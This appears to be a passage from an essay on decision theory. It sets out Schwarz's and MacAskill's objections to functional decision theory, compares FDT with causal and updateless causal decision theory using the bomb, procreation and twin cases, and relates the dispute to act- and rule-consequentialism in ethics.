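If the agent were not certain, Guaranteed Payoffs would no longer apply, and even CDT could recommend the left box. Suppose that the predictor shows a bomb to a conscious simulation of the agent, and that both care only about what happens to the real agent. If the agent expects to take the left box, the simulation always sees a bomb, but the real agent sees one only once in 10²⁴ cases. On seeing a bomb, she should therefore be almost sure that she is the simulation. If she is, taking the left box physically causes the predictor to leave the real agent's left box empty, which saves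 the real agent $100. She should take it if the cost of death is below about $10²⁶, as under FDT. But if she expects to take the right box, she and the simulation will almost always both see a bomb. She is then about equally likely to be either, and CDT recommends paying $100 for the right box. So CDT can support either choice, depending on which one she expects to make.

### When the function's other users matter

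Schwarz's next objection concerns logical dependence as well as updatelessness. Someone is deciding whether to have children. She is sure having them would make her miserable, but she would rather live miserably than never have existed. She has reason to think her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, she might never have been born, so FDT recommends that she have them.

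Suppose she values living without children at 10, living miserably with them at 5, and never existing at 0. Let q be the probability that her father's choice came from the same function as hers.

- If the function returns "have children", she gets 5.
- If it returns "have none", she gets (1 − q) × 10.

FDT therefore recommends having children if q is above one half. CDT recommends having none, because she already exists. Updateless CDT also recommends having none, because her rule had no physical influence on her father. FDT and updateless CDT thus give different recommendations in this case, though not in the bomb case.

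The same commenter sees an infinite regress in the story. If every ancestor followed FDT and had children only because of a parent's choice, nothing explains how the line began. But if the father only probably followed FDT, the commenter thinks FDT does better because it makes the person more likely to exist. Schwarz replies that he meant the father's choice to be uncertain, and that he sees no meaningful statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better here. Among people who have been born, they are more miserable than followers of CDT, and they do better only if one also counts people who might have been born but were not.

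Schwarz also thinks an engineer could get the benefits of FDT by building an agent that follows CDT but cares about different things. Suppose an agent in the twin dilemma, with the usual payoffs, cares as much about her twin's money as her own. If the twin cooperates, cooperating yields a total of $2,000,000 and defecting $1,001,000. If the twin defects, cooperating yields $1,001,000 and defecting $2,000. Cooperating yields more in both cases, so CDT recommends it. Similarly, a person too proud to pay a blackmailer can follow CDT and refuse. Schwarz suggests that evolution may have favoured concern for others and a vengeful streak for reasons of this kind. Such agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such problems almost never arise in a world like ours.

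His proposal explains how cooperative people could follow CDT, but it does not answer the question FDT was meant to answer, which is what an agent should do if she cares only about her own money. The proposal keeps CDT's way of ranking acts but changes the values on which the ranking is based.

### Acts and rules in ethics

Moral philosophers have a similar dispute about acts and rules. An act-utilitarian judges each act by its effect on total wellbeing. A rule-consequentialist judges sets of rules by their consequences, and judges an act by whether it follows the best set. She may therefore hold that someone should keep a promise even when breaking it would do slightly more good. MacAskill calls such a theory direct about rules and indirect about acts. Updateless CDT has the same form, and FDT is direct about outputs and indirect about bodily acts.

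MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares leave it unclear whether FDT assesses acts, agents or ways of deciding. CDT and EDT offer a standard for which acts are right, and that standard need not be a good procedure for finding them. In chess, checkmate determines who wins, but a player also needs rules of thumb about openings and the value of pieces. If FDT is a procedure, how good it is depends on the world and on the person using it. MacAskill says he follows rough rules of thumb himself, because no human brain could do the calculations any of the three theories requires.

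Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT. MacAskill answers that this depends on what the parent knows. If he knew what was in the boxes and she did not, he would hope that she followed CDT and took both. If she might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope that she followed EDT. But following EDT would not remove the gene, so the second hope makes sense only because her following it would be good news. In the smoking lesion problem, Yudkowsky and Soares reject judging choices by whether they would be good news, so what a parent would be glad to hear is a poor test of their theory.

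MacAskill prefers what he calls global CDT, which judges acts, dispositions and everything else directly by what they cause. On this view, it can be right to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma and also right to be the sort of person who cooperates, if others respond to that disposition. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) instead treats choices like taking the left box as cooperation with one's past self, a consideration that lies outside decision theory. The essay claims that this gives the same recommendations as the decision theories it reinterprets but is less counterintuitive.

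The comparison with ethics fails in several ways. Rule-consequentialists usually ask what would happen if everyone followed a rule, and they judge the result by how good it is for everyone. An agent using updateless CDT or FDT asks what would follow from her own rule or output, and she may care only about herself.

Also, a moral rule often conflicts with the best act because it is too general. A rule to keep promises comes closer to recommending the best act if one adds exceptions for every case in which breaking a promise would do more good. The rule "take the left box if it contains a bomb" already covers a single, precisely described situation, but it still conflicts with the best act there because the predictor responds to the rule before the situation arises.

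The largest difference is that CDT and FDT disagree about what depends on the agent's choice. A rule-consequentialist and an act-utilitarian can agree about everything that one broken promise would cause, and about everything that would happen if everybody broke promises, and still disagree about which of these matters morally. In Newcomb's problem, an FDT agent leaves the $1,000 because she thinks taking both boxes would probably make her poorer, not out of loyalty to a good rule.
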